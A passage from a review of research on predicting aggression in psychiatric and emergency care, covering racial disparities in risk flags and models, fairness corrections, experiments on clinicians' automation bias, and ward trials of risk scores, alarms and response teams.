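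Some of the apparent errors in both studies may be correct predictions of incidents that nurses then prevented. The model and the nurses overestimated risk for largely the same groups, so there is little sign that software would have corrected this pattern in the nurses' ratings. It is unclear which was more biased, because one study measured errors per day and the other per stay.

### Flags on children's records

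*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) examines a less structured kind of judgement. At an urban children's emergency department in the United States, social workers answer a few questions about a patient's aggression, such as whether the patient has a history of violence or recently tried to harm someone. The form produces no score, so the social worker reads the answers and chooses a low, moderate or high risk flag. A high flag reappears at every later emergency visit within the health system, even if a later assessment puts the child at low risk.

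The researchers analysed 5,121 mental health visits from 2020 to 2022. Social workers completed the form about equally often for all racial and ethnic groups, but they gave a high-risk flag at 19.8% of assessed visits by Black patients, 9.8% of those by White patients and 4.7% of those by Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, sex and type of insurance, the odds of a high-risk flag were 1.71 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Hispanic patients were flagged less often than White patients, so minority groups do not all face the same error.

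Foltz and colleagues also compared 299 cases with nearly identical answers, which recorded a history of violence but no other aggressive behaviour. Social workers flagged 72 of 222 Black patients and 3 of 28 White patients, so the odds of being flagged were four times as high for Black patients. This is the study's most striking result, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio, from 1.16 to 13.69, also makes it the least certain. If social workers had flagged just three more White patients, the odds ratio would have been about 1.8.

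The study does not record whether violence followed, so it shows that flagging was unequal but not which flags were wrong. The social workers may also have known things that were not on the form. Still, larger studies also found unequal flagging. *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher flag rates for Black than for White children across 55,865 hospital encounters, particularly among children under eight. It suggests that staff may be reacting to Black families as well as to the patients. In adult emergency care, *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.0 flags per 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 White patients.

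Foltz and colleagues suggest using a validated tool with standard scoring, but warn that even these tools need continued checks. The Toronto ratings support the warning, because the DASA has standard scoring and nurses' errors with it were still unequal.

### Missed events at Waypoint

PRIME, the model from the Waypoint hospital in Ontario, has a different problem. Dolatabadi and colleagues report these results for 2024:

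| Group | Patients | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 570 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Black | 73 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| First Nations | 19 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Other | 238 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

PRIME gave advance warning of 38 of every 100 adverse events among White patients, but only 16 of every 100 among Black patients. These events include self-harm as well as violence, so when PRIME misses one, staff may not go to a patient in distress until there is a crisis, when they have fewer gentle options.

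Models over-flag a group when features common in that group, such as police admission, raise scores across the group, so that more calm patients cross the threshold. They miss events when the group's scores are too low, or when warning signs learned from other patients do not fit the group. PRIME's results may include both kinds of miss. It ranked First Nations patients by risk fairly well, which suggests that their scores were mostly too low and that a lower threshold might help. It ranked Black patients poorly, so a lower threshold would catch more events but also produce many false alerts. A model can also wrongly flag calm patients and miss events in the same group. Dolatabadi and colleagues published no false positive rates by race, so readers cannot tell whether that happened at Waypoint.

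The researchers attribute the gaps to the small number of Black and First Nations patients in the data. That is plausible but perhaps incomplete, because the AUC was higher for First Nations patients than for Black patients, even though there were fewer First Nations patients. All these figures are uncertain. If Black patients had incidents as often as other patients did, the recall of 0.16 is based on only about 22 people who had incidents.

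### Removing race from the inputs

Race was one of PRIME's inputs but had a fairly small influence on its predictions. Even if race were removed, other data could carry the same information. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive care patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, then trained models to predict each patient's recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74. Its most useful input was oxygen saturation, measured with a pulse oximeter, a sensor whose readings are known to be affected by skin colour.

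A psychiatric record contains much more obvious clues to a patient's race. In Toronto, housing and police admission accounted for part of the link between race and wrong ratings, and both would remain in the data if race were deleted. Models that read free text, like the Dutch and Danish ones, can also draw clues from the wording of notes. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) shows that clinicians' notes differ by patients' race in ways that models can detect, and that this leads to different recommendations.

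Removing race from a model can also change its predictions while barely affecting its overall accuracy. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two models on emergency visits in Boston that were identical except that only one included race. The AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without it. Including race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9% for White patients and lowered it by 3.1% for Black patients and 5.0% for Hispanic patients.

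Neither of the two models is obviously fairer. The hospital had admitted 43% of White patients and 29% of Black patients. If the Black patients were less ill on average, the model without race overstates their need for a bed, but if the hospital had sent home Black patients who needed one, the model with race reproduces that mistake. Predictions of aggression raise the same question whenever recorded incidents reflect staff reactions as well as patients' behaviour.

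Hospitals also need to keep race in their records, because nobody can run an audit without it. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) recommends checking whether a model uses race information embedded in other data as a shortcut.

### Correcting models and correcting clinicians

Some economists and computer scientists reply that a biased model is still preferable to biased people because it is easier to fix. Mullainathan (2019) made this case in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, after helping to uncover racial bias in a program that selected patients for extra care. As Velichkovska and colleagues recount, the program predicted the cost of care, so Black patients received the same scores as White patients who were considerably less ill. Mullainathan's article describes a prototype that removed the bias and a free service, used by many health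 systems, to help them build their own. Training clinicians to recognise their unconscious bias, by contrast, had a modest effect at best.

The reply is partly right about measurement, because a researcher can run a program twice on the same record, changing only the patient's race or mode of arrival, and nobody can do that with a nurse on a ward. But Dharma and colleagues measured nurses' errors by patient group quite well, because the nurses had written down a score each time. A hospital that uses the DASA could do the same without buying any software.

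Bias is harder to correct in predictions of aggression than it was in the cost program, where the developers could replace cost with a better measure of illness. Hospitals have no equally good replacement for incident reports and restraint orders, so a developer may equalise error rates that are measured against biased records.

Technical corrections narrow gaps between groups in other fields, but they often make predictions worse for one group or overall. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested three methods on models for opioid addiction treatment. Reweighing, one of the three, gives some past patients more influence during training to weaken the link between group and outcome. In the simplest model, it cut an error rate for Black patients from 65% to 42%, but raised the rate for White patients from 35% to 41%. In *The Effect of Enforcing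 Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025), corrections reduced the gaps in all three datasets but lowered performance on average, badly in one dataset and hardly at all in another.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model whose developers roughly halved the racial gaps in one diagnosis among women while maintaining its overall performance. Aggression models, however, mostly use rows of coded data, and *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds that with such data, improving results for one group tends to worsen them for another. It also describes "leveling down", in which a correction makes results equal by making them worse for everyone. On a psychiatric ward, that could mean more false alerts about White patients and no fewer about Black patients.

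The Toronto researchers call for corrections, and Dolatabadi and colleagues plan some for PRIME, but neither team has yet shown that corrections work for predicting aggression. Even with a corrected model, clinicians would still receive the alerts and decide what to do. A nurse who is already wary of a patient because the police brought him in may take a high score as a second reason for concern, although the score may be high for the same reason.

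## Experiments on how people rely on automated advice

Researchers can test how people respond to automated advice by giving them the same case with different advice, chosen at random, and recording what they decide. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. None of the experiments described below measured restraint, seclusion or forced medication. In the closest one, people chose between medical help and the police.

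### An instruction or a description of risk

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same summary could describe a White man to one participant and a Black man to another.

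One group received no advice. The other four received advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for Black or Muslim men. The researchers created the bias by training the model further on just 2,000 short sentences. Some of these participants saw an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw only a flag for risk of violence.

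The table gives the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A value above 1 means they called the police more often.

| Advice | Black men, compared with White men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | Police advised or call flagged, compared with not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
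| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men. Lay people who saw the biased instruction reacted in much the same way, with odds ratios of 1.55 for Black men and 1.72 for Muslim men.

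The strongest evidence, in the last column, is that clinicians followed the biased model when it gave an instruction and ignored it when it only flagged a risk. The two confidence intervals do not overlap. The evidence that a flag prevents racial disparities is weaker, because the intervals around 1.54 and 1.12 overlap widely. But lay people showed the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

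The biased flag did no harm because clinicians did not follow it, though they did respond somewhat to the unbiased flag. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. A program that overestimates risk for one group only slightly might not seem unreasonable to them. The researchers also caution that the summaries stated race and religion in writing, which may not trigger unconscious bias the way a face or voice would. The clinicians' even-handedness without advice is therefore weak evidence of how they behave at work.

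When a protocol recommends responses to a score, as the one Griffith and colleagues tested does, ward staff may read the score itself as an instruction rather than a warning.

Later work also gives reason to doubt that simply describing a risk is harmless. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients' vital signs and lab results. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI help, a percentage for the risk of an emergency, highlighted data, or both the percentage and the highlights.

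*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases with and without AI. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means they no longer distinguished the two at all, and a larger fall means they were more worried about patients who were not having an emergency than about those who were. The highlighted data could have exposed a wrong prediction, but adding it made little difference.

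The percentage changed judgement a great deal even though it was not an instruction, possibly because a concern rating is easier to shift than a decision to call the police. If so, a risk score could make a nurse more frightened of the patient before she enters the room, even if it does not directly make her choose restraint.

Withholding recommendations can also have drawbacks. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians to decide under time limits whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A computer summary of the child's condition did not significantly improve their decisions (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98), but a summary with a recommendation did (1.80, 1.21 to 2.70), even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. However, the difference between the two kinds of support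 was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It can lead staff to act on a wrong alert, for example by sedating a calm patient because a program flagged him, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead staff to do nothing for a plainly distressed patient because no alert came, which they call an error of omission.

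Errors of commission can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the system seem more reliable than a violence alert would ever seem to ward staff.

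Omission is harder to study because researchers have to measure the effect of absent advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured this effect in 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients who were struggling to breathe, and an AI model estimated how likely each of three causes was. In cases where the model was wrong, the clinicians were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw its predictions.

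A second group saw a version that replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment more often than they did without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have detected the condition when it deferred, but some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have it. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

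Violence prediction models such as PRIME miss most events, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a patient is safe. A nurse who becomes less watchful when no alert appears may be worse off than one working without the model.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Twelve of the 35 clinicians in the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues disregarded the recommendations, some because they thought them too crude for the decision and others because they did not know how the system had been trained. In 69 decisions, participants gave a wrong answer even though they were shown a correct recommendation. In 51 of those, they had chosen their answer before the recommendation appeared and kept it. Outside experiments, nurses in a Dutch pilot also rejected a program's scores.

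Distrust of automated advice is often reasonable. Most of the Danish restraint model's alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed all of them would usually be right, but she would miss the patients it flagged correctly. A nurse can also follow or ignore every alert without looking at the patient.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to make staff record their own view before they see the score. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, used this order with 420 primary care doctors in the United States. The doctors read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They rated whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for referral to a formal assessment. They then read a description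 of an invented AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to the depression or ADHD version, a short or long description of the tool, and advice for or against the antidepressant or referral.

The article gives percentages, and the numbers of doctors below are the ones that fit them.

| Doctor's first judgement | Tool's advice | Doctors | Changed their decision |
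|---|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | Treat | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Not a good candidate | Do not treat | 33 | 6 (18%) |
| Good candidate | Do not treat | 181 | 39 (22%) |
| Good candidate | Treat | 176 | 8 (5%) |

Some doctors changed their decision even when the tool agreed with them, possibly because they gave their first judgement on a five-point scale with a neutral option but had to answer yes or no at the end. A fairer measure of the tool's influence is therefore how much more often doctors changed their decision when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. Among doctors who began against treatment, disagreement raised the rate of change by about 49 percentage points, from 18% to 67%. Among those who began in favour, it raised the rate by 17 points, from 5% to 22%.

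The doctors followed advice to act more readily than advice to hold back. That would be worrying if it also applied to restraint, but the group that changed most had only about 30 doctors. The tool's advice to treat was also stated with more certainty than its advice against treatment, so the doctors may have been responding to the certainty.

Every doctor in the experiment recorded a judgement before seeing the tool's advice, so the experiment cannot show whether judging first made them more independent. But the results show that recording a first judgement is not enough to stop people from abandoning it. The doctors' own accounts of the tool's influence were also unreliable. Of the 30 doctors whom the tool advised to treat against their first judgement, 20 changed their decision, but only eight said they would have decided differently without the tool. A hospital that asks nurses whether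 an alert influenced them may get equally unreliable answers.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also obtained independent judgements first. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with the output of a working AI program. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common DNA test.

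In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer after the program gave wrong advice. This kind of automation bias was possible only when the program was wrong and the expert had first been right, so its rate in those assessments must have been higher than 7%. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led an expert to replace a wrong answer with a right one. The program still helped overall. When experts had no time limit, its advice reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

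The experiment also measured anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. The researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × program's estimate

The weight w runs from 0, if the expert ignores the program, to 1, if the expert copies it. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the program's, so an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw 40% would typically finish a little under 30%. The program's true influence may be smaller, because the round with AI always came second and no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who did better just from making a second attempt would also have moved towards the program's estimate whenever that estimate was accurate.

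Mastrianni and colleagues review experiments in which people had to wait for a recommendation or give a provisional answer before seeing it. These requirements can make people less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and users tend to find such systems less useful.

When most alerts are false, judging first could be worthwhile even if it reduced acceptance of correct and false alerts equally. Suppose staff receive 100 alerts, 28 of them correct, and would normally follow 80% of each kind. If judging first reduced that to 50%, they would follow 36 false alerts instead of about 58, and 14 correct ones instead of about 22. That is worthwhile if following an alert means giving an injection, but if it means sitting down with the patient, staff would mainly lose useful conversations.

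A first judgement can also become an anchor. In one experiment reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, people saw a prediction at the start and moved away from wrong predictions less when they had little time. In another, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and they stuck more closely to that answer when they had little time. Judging first can therefore protect a patient from a program's error but not from a nurse's prejudice. If a nurse writes "dangerous" because the police brought the man in, that judgement is not an independent check.

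### Time pressure and workload

Half of the pathology estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. Automation bias was equally frequent with and without this time pressure, with 19 cases in 280 assessments in each condition. When experts followed the program to a wrong answer, their average error was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few cases. There is firmer evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (copying it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

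Rosbach and colleagues cite some studies from other fields in which people relied more on automation when short of time, and others in which they relied less. Perhaps people in a hurry sometimes rely on the advice and sometimes have no time to read it. In the trauma experiment, a correct recommendation came too late in 103 of 306 decisions, because the clinician had already answered and moved on.

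Requiring staff to make their own judgement before they see the advice may slow them down when time is short. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were not medical experts chose medication under time pressure. They answered faster, and about as accurately, when they got advice at the start rather than after a first judgement. On a ward, a nurse has time for a first judgement when the alert covers the next 24 hours, but not when someone is already swinging a chair.

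A countdown also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a busy shift well. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are under pressure from the number of cases they have, not from a running clock. Earlier research has mainly linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, and it may also depend on how hard the advice is to verify. To verify a violence alert, a nurse has to leave other work and spend time with the patient, which is hardest to make time for when the ward is short of staff. None of these experiments tested this by varying how many patients a person had to look after.

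### Experience and confidence

Experience usually reduces reliance on wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. Very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, so reliance was about 0.18 lower among experts with more than 15 years of experience than among those with less than five.

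Experienced clinicians may also be better at recognising good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary care doctors on ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means that the tool misled people towards wrong diagnoses. Students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. A second index, which measures how far people held on to wrong diagnoses despite the tool, fell from 1.1 for students to 0.68 for the experienced doctors. It would have risen if the experienced doctors had simply resisted advice more.

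Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a program's mistakes. Adam and colleagues likewise found that clinicians followed a program's instruction to call the police nearly as readily as lay people did. Experience may help most in tasks practised with feedback, such as reading images. Predicting violence offers less feedback, because a nurse who restrains a patient never learns whether he would have hit anyone.

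Confidence is a poor guide to whether people are thinking independently. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied somewhat less on the program, but those who were confident while using it relied on it more. Average confidence was also higher with the program than without it. A nurse's confidence after reading an alert may likewise come from the alert.

### Responsibility for the decision

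Fear of blame may make people follow advice they doubt. Participants in the trauma experiment worried that ignoring a recommendation could damage trust in the team or have legal consequences. One surgical trainee said junior doctors might be more afraid to go against the AI because they would assume it had learned from the best standard. Ryan and colleagues suggest that liability could also explain why the doctors in their study so readily followed advice to treat, but they did not test this. They cite research in which doctors' use of AI advice depended on whether they knew the advice would stay in the patient's file.

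Nurses on a psychiatric ward could have more incentive to follow a high risk score than to disregard it. If a nurse disregards a high score and the patient then injures someone, the record shows that she did not follow a warning. If she has a calm patient restrained because of a false alert and nothing happens afterwards, the record may look like successful prevention. A legal duty of human oversight could make a named person responsible without changing these incentives. An experiment could test their effect by telling some participants that a reviewer will examine every warning they disregard, and others that a reviewer will examine every unnecessary restraint.

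### From written cases to a ward

Participants in these experiments were in no danger of being hit by a patient. A nurse who has been punched by a patient may react much more strongly to a red "high risk" label than a doctor reading about an antidepressant. Ryan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether doctors would defer to AI more or less in riskier situations. The doctors in their study were deciding on fairly low-risk treatment, for which "act" was a cautious choice. Staff who fear injury may also see restraint as cautious, although it is dangerous for the patient.

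Other differences suggest that staff might rely on alerts less than the experiments imply. Participants had only the text or image on the screen, so a line of advice was a large part of their information. A nurse may have known the patient for weeks and can see whether he is asleep. Ward staff also receive alerts every day and can learn that most are false, whereas participants saw only a handful of cases and had little chance to learn how often the program was wrong.

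Participants in these experiments decided alone, but restraint usually involves a team. A colleague might question a doubtful alert, or several people might arrive already convinced because they have all read the same score.

Wrong advice leads some trained people to abandon correct judgements. This finding is the most likely to carry over to decisions about restraint, because it recurs across different specialties and study designs. The size of the effect varies too much to predict how many patients staff would restrain because of a false alert. It ranges from a 7% rate in pathology to a fall in accuracy of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists. A hospital could get closer to an answer through training exercises in which an actor plays an agitated patient. It could give a false alert to randomly chosen teams and no alert to the others, while observers record whether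 staff begin by talking to the patient or by taking hold of him.

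## Trials of risk scores and alarms on wards

Trials on wards measure what happened to patients after staff began using a score or an alarm. The main difficulty is that wards usually introduced something else along with the score, such as training, a list of recommended measures or a daily meeting, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

### The Melbourne trial

Griffith and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the score from the effect of the response. In 2018 they ran a crossover trial on two 17-bed secure units for men, with 77 patients and 36 nurses. For the first two months, nurses on both units scored patients on an electronic DASA. One unit, chosen at random, then added the program's recommended interventions for two months while the other continued with the score alone. Both units used the score alone for another two months and then swapped roles.

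Nurses used a score throughout, so the trial tested the recommendations and the accompanying training (two three-hour sessions before each unit began using them), not the score itself. With the recommendations, the odds that a patient was aggressive on a given day were 0.56 times the odds at baseline (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.70). If patients had been aggressive on 10% of days at baseline, they would have been aggressive on about 6% of days with the recommendations. The table shows what nurses did differently.

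| Intervention | Odds ratio, compared with baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Reassurance | 4.05 (3.09–5.29) |
| Distraction | 3.41 (2.64–4.42) |
| One-to-one nursing | 2.61 (1.98–3.45) |
| De-escalation | 1.50 (1.22–1.83) |
| Limit setting | 1.37 (1.23–1.83) |
| As-needed medication | 0.64 (0.50–0.83) |

Seclusion fell from 22.3 episodes per 1,000 bed days at baseline to 16.2 with the recommendations, but the researchers report no significance test for this. Based on the bed days in their table of incidents, those rates correspond to about 33 and 22 episodes, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

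Nurses did not cut back on interventions that the protocol advises against at a patient's risk level, and the program did not warn them which to avoid. They used reassurance and limit setting more than before, although the protocol advises against both at moderate risk. Aggression still fell, perhaps more because nurses spent more time with patients than because they matched their responses to the score.

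The random draw strengthens the evidence less than it seems to, because the published odds ratios compare the months with recommendations with the baseline months, which always came first, rather than with the other unit during the same months. Staff recorded 304 aggressive incidents at baseline and 75 with the recommendations, over a similar number of bed days. Anything else that changed during the year could have contributed, including the departure or recovery of a few patients, and two patients were far more assaultive than the rest. Physical incidents fell from 82 to 17, but too few patients were physically aggressive for the researchers to test the difference.

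Everyone knew which unit had the recommendations, and the nurses who followed them also recorded the incidents. With only two units, a few new nurses on one of them could have affected the results.

### Structured scoring in Switzerland and the Netherlands

Two earlier trials compared wards that used a score with wards that did not. *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse, Delespaul and Didden, 2020) cites both as finding less aggression and less coercion, although its own results were different.

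In the Swiss trial, published in 2008, researchers randomly assigned four acute psychiatric wards to use a score and five to wait. Another five wards chose to use the score and were not randomised. Nurses rated each new patient twice a day for three days on a version of the BVC that adds the nurse's overall impression and runs from 0 to 12. The researchers expressed the risk as a frequency, so staff knew that about 1 in 4 patients scoring 10 or more would physically attack someone during the next shift.

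The researchers suggested that staff discuss preventive measures from a list on the form for scores of 7 to 9, and recommended a meeting of the whole team for scores of 10 or more. The list began with observation, conversation and a walk outdoors, but also included seclusion, injections and physical restraint. The table gives events per 100 patient-days before and after the wards adopted the score. Coercive measures include seclusion, mechanical restraint and forced injections.

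| Wards | Severe aggression | Coercive measures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned to the score | 1.33 → 0.78 | 2.40 → 1.75 |
| Chose the score | 0.83 → 0.40 | 1.43 → 0.57 |
| Control | 1.12 → 0.95 | 1.09 → 1.20 |

Coercion fell by 27% on the wards assigned to use the risk score and rose by 10% on the control wards. But the assigned wards had started with more than twice as much coercion, and all four described aggression as a big or very big problem. Wards that are doing unusually badly tend to improve whatever staff do, and even after improving, these wards used more coercion than the control wards. The confidence intervals were calculated as if every patient-day were independent, although the trial randomised only nine wards, so they understate the uncertainty.

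The wards that chose to use the risk score improved most. Their staff may have been more motivated, or their patients may have been easier to calm because fewer had schizophrenia. Nobody recorded which preventive measures staff used after a high score, so the trial cannot show whether the rating, the list or the team discussion reduced coercion.

The Dutch trial, published in 2011, covered 597 patients on four wards in Rotterdam. After a ten-week baseline, two wards spent 30 weeks using the Crisis Monitor, a set of rating scales that includes the BVC, and discussed the results every day. The other two wards relied on clinical judgement. Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on the Crisis Monitor wards and rose from 3.5 to 3.9 a week on the others.

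The Crisis Monitor did not significantly reduce the number of seclusions or of secluded patients, but staff ended seclusion sooner. The average seclusion (total hours divided by episodes) fell from about 28 hours to about 17 on the Crisis Monitor wards and stayed at 29 to 30 hours on the control wards. The researchers suggest that daily ratings made teams notice when a secluded patient's risk had fallen. A score can therefore help staff decide when to let someone out, a use that gets much less attention than warning of risk.

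However, the evidence for shorter seclusion is weaker than it looks. The published confidence interval is as narrow as if every hour of seclusion were a separate event. Counted that way, one patient secluded for two days would contribute 48 events. A few long seclusions could therefore account for much of the difference.

Florisse and colleagues then tried the Crisis Monitor on a 22-bed ward in the south of the Netherlands, comparing 26 weeks before its introduction with 26 weeks after. Aggression did not fall. Seclusions went from 73 to 75, and their average length rose from 20.5 to 30.9 hours. Staff gave involuntary medication 75 times before and 86 times after, although the second period had fewer admissions.

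The researchers also sent nurses signals at random moments and asked what they had just been doing. Administration took up 26% of these moments before the Crisis Monitor and 33% after, while contact with patients fell from 30% to 24%. The overall test of how nurses divided their time was not significant, but the researchers estimated that the ratings took about 25 hours of staff time a week. Nurses also reported more stress and felt less safe. If time with patients is what prevents aggression, a long set of ratings could use up the time with patients that it is meant to direct.

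The study covered one ward and had no control group. An exceptionally violent patient stayed there for four months of the second period, though Florisse and colleagues report that removing outliers did not change the result. Staff had already halved their use of coercive measures before the study began, which left less room for improvement. The Crisis Monitor may help most on wards where staff do not yet look for early signs of aggression. Florisse and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to use structured scoring to reduce aggression or coercion, and cite an earlier evaluation in a general hospital that also found no benefit.

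### Scores without a set response

If the score itself changed what staff do, it should also reduce restraint when a hospital introduces nothing else. *Scoping review of interventions that reduce mechanical restraint in the emergency department* (Lee, Lown and colleagues, 2024) found two studies of this kind. In one, staff used 20 restraints in 594 visits before they began rating patients on an agitation scale, and 18 in 701 visits afterwards. In the other, an emergency psychiatric area introduced the BVC, and incidents of seclusion or restraint went from 3.2% of patients to 2.8%. Neither reduction was significant. The second hospital then installed a door that limited movement between parts of the unit, and the figure fell to 1.8%.

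Lee and colleagues suggest that adding an assessment tool may not prepare staff to handle aggression differently. That is plausible, but these studies cannot rule out a useful effect. In the first study, restraint fell from 3.4 to 2.6 per 100 visits, a drop of about a quarter. A study would need around 7,000 visits in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

*Feasibility of Using Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression to Reduce Agitation* (Mathew, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes two acute psychiatric units in New York State where nurses recorded DASA scores on paper, with no recommended response to them. The scores were not significantly associated with emergency medication, seclusion or restraint on any of the first seven days of a patient's stay.

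This is weak evidence that staff ignored the scores. The researchers say they compared patients who needed an intervention on a given day with those who did not. But they list 51 patients as needing one on day one, the same number as needed medication at any point in the week, so they may have compared the wrong groups. Of the 20 nurses who answered a survey, 18 disagreed that the DASA helped them understand how agitated a patient was, and only six thought it would be useful even if the hospital linked it to preventive measures.

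In East London, a ward doctor completed the DASA on weekdays for two weeks. *Implementing Doctor-Led DASA-IV to Inform MDT Risk Assessment* (Mansoor, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) reports incidents on five patient-days (11.4%) before those weeks and four (10.0%) during them. These numbers are far too small to show whether scoring made a difference.

### Response teams

Hospitals can also improve how staff respond to agitation without predicting it. The largest study in the review by Lee and colleagues covered 634,578 visits to an urban emergency department in the United States between 2015 and 2021. The hospital trained staff to work together when a patient became agitated, and in 2019 it introduced a response team. A doctor, a nurse, a technician and security officers went into the room with assigned roles, while other staff waited outside. Restraint fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of visits.

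This study was the only one of the 13 in the review with a low risk of bias, because the researchers followed the restraint rate over several years and allowed for other influences. However, it had no comparison hospital, and the period with the team included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In another study in the review, a children's hospital introduced a dedicated mental health team and made its emergency department physically safer. Physical restraint fell from 1.7% to 0.1% of mental health visits, or from roughly 13 children to one. It is impossible to separate the effect of the team from that of the changes to the building.

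A randomised trial of a similar idea had a less encouraging result. *Promoting patient and nurse safety* (Hasselblad, Morrison and colleagues, 2022) reports the DEMEANOR trial, in which a psychiatric nurse and a social worker, with a psychiatrist to consult, supported staff on two hospital units. The team switched units every month, so each unit served as the other's comparison. There were 1,841 patients on the unit with the team and 1,959 on the unit without it. The researchers found no difference in documented violence risk, injurious behaviour, behavioural interventions or the use of sitters, who stay with a patient to keep watch.

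Nurses nevertheless rated the team as their most useful support in managing disruptive patients. They may have been wrong about its effect, or the trial may have missed a benefit. The trial relied on nurses' records, and a team that encourages nurses to notice and report problems can raise the recorded number even while the real number falls. Nurses may also have kept using what they had learned after the team moved to the other unit. Staff documented behavioural problems in only 203 patient encounters, so for most patients the team had nothing to improve.

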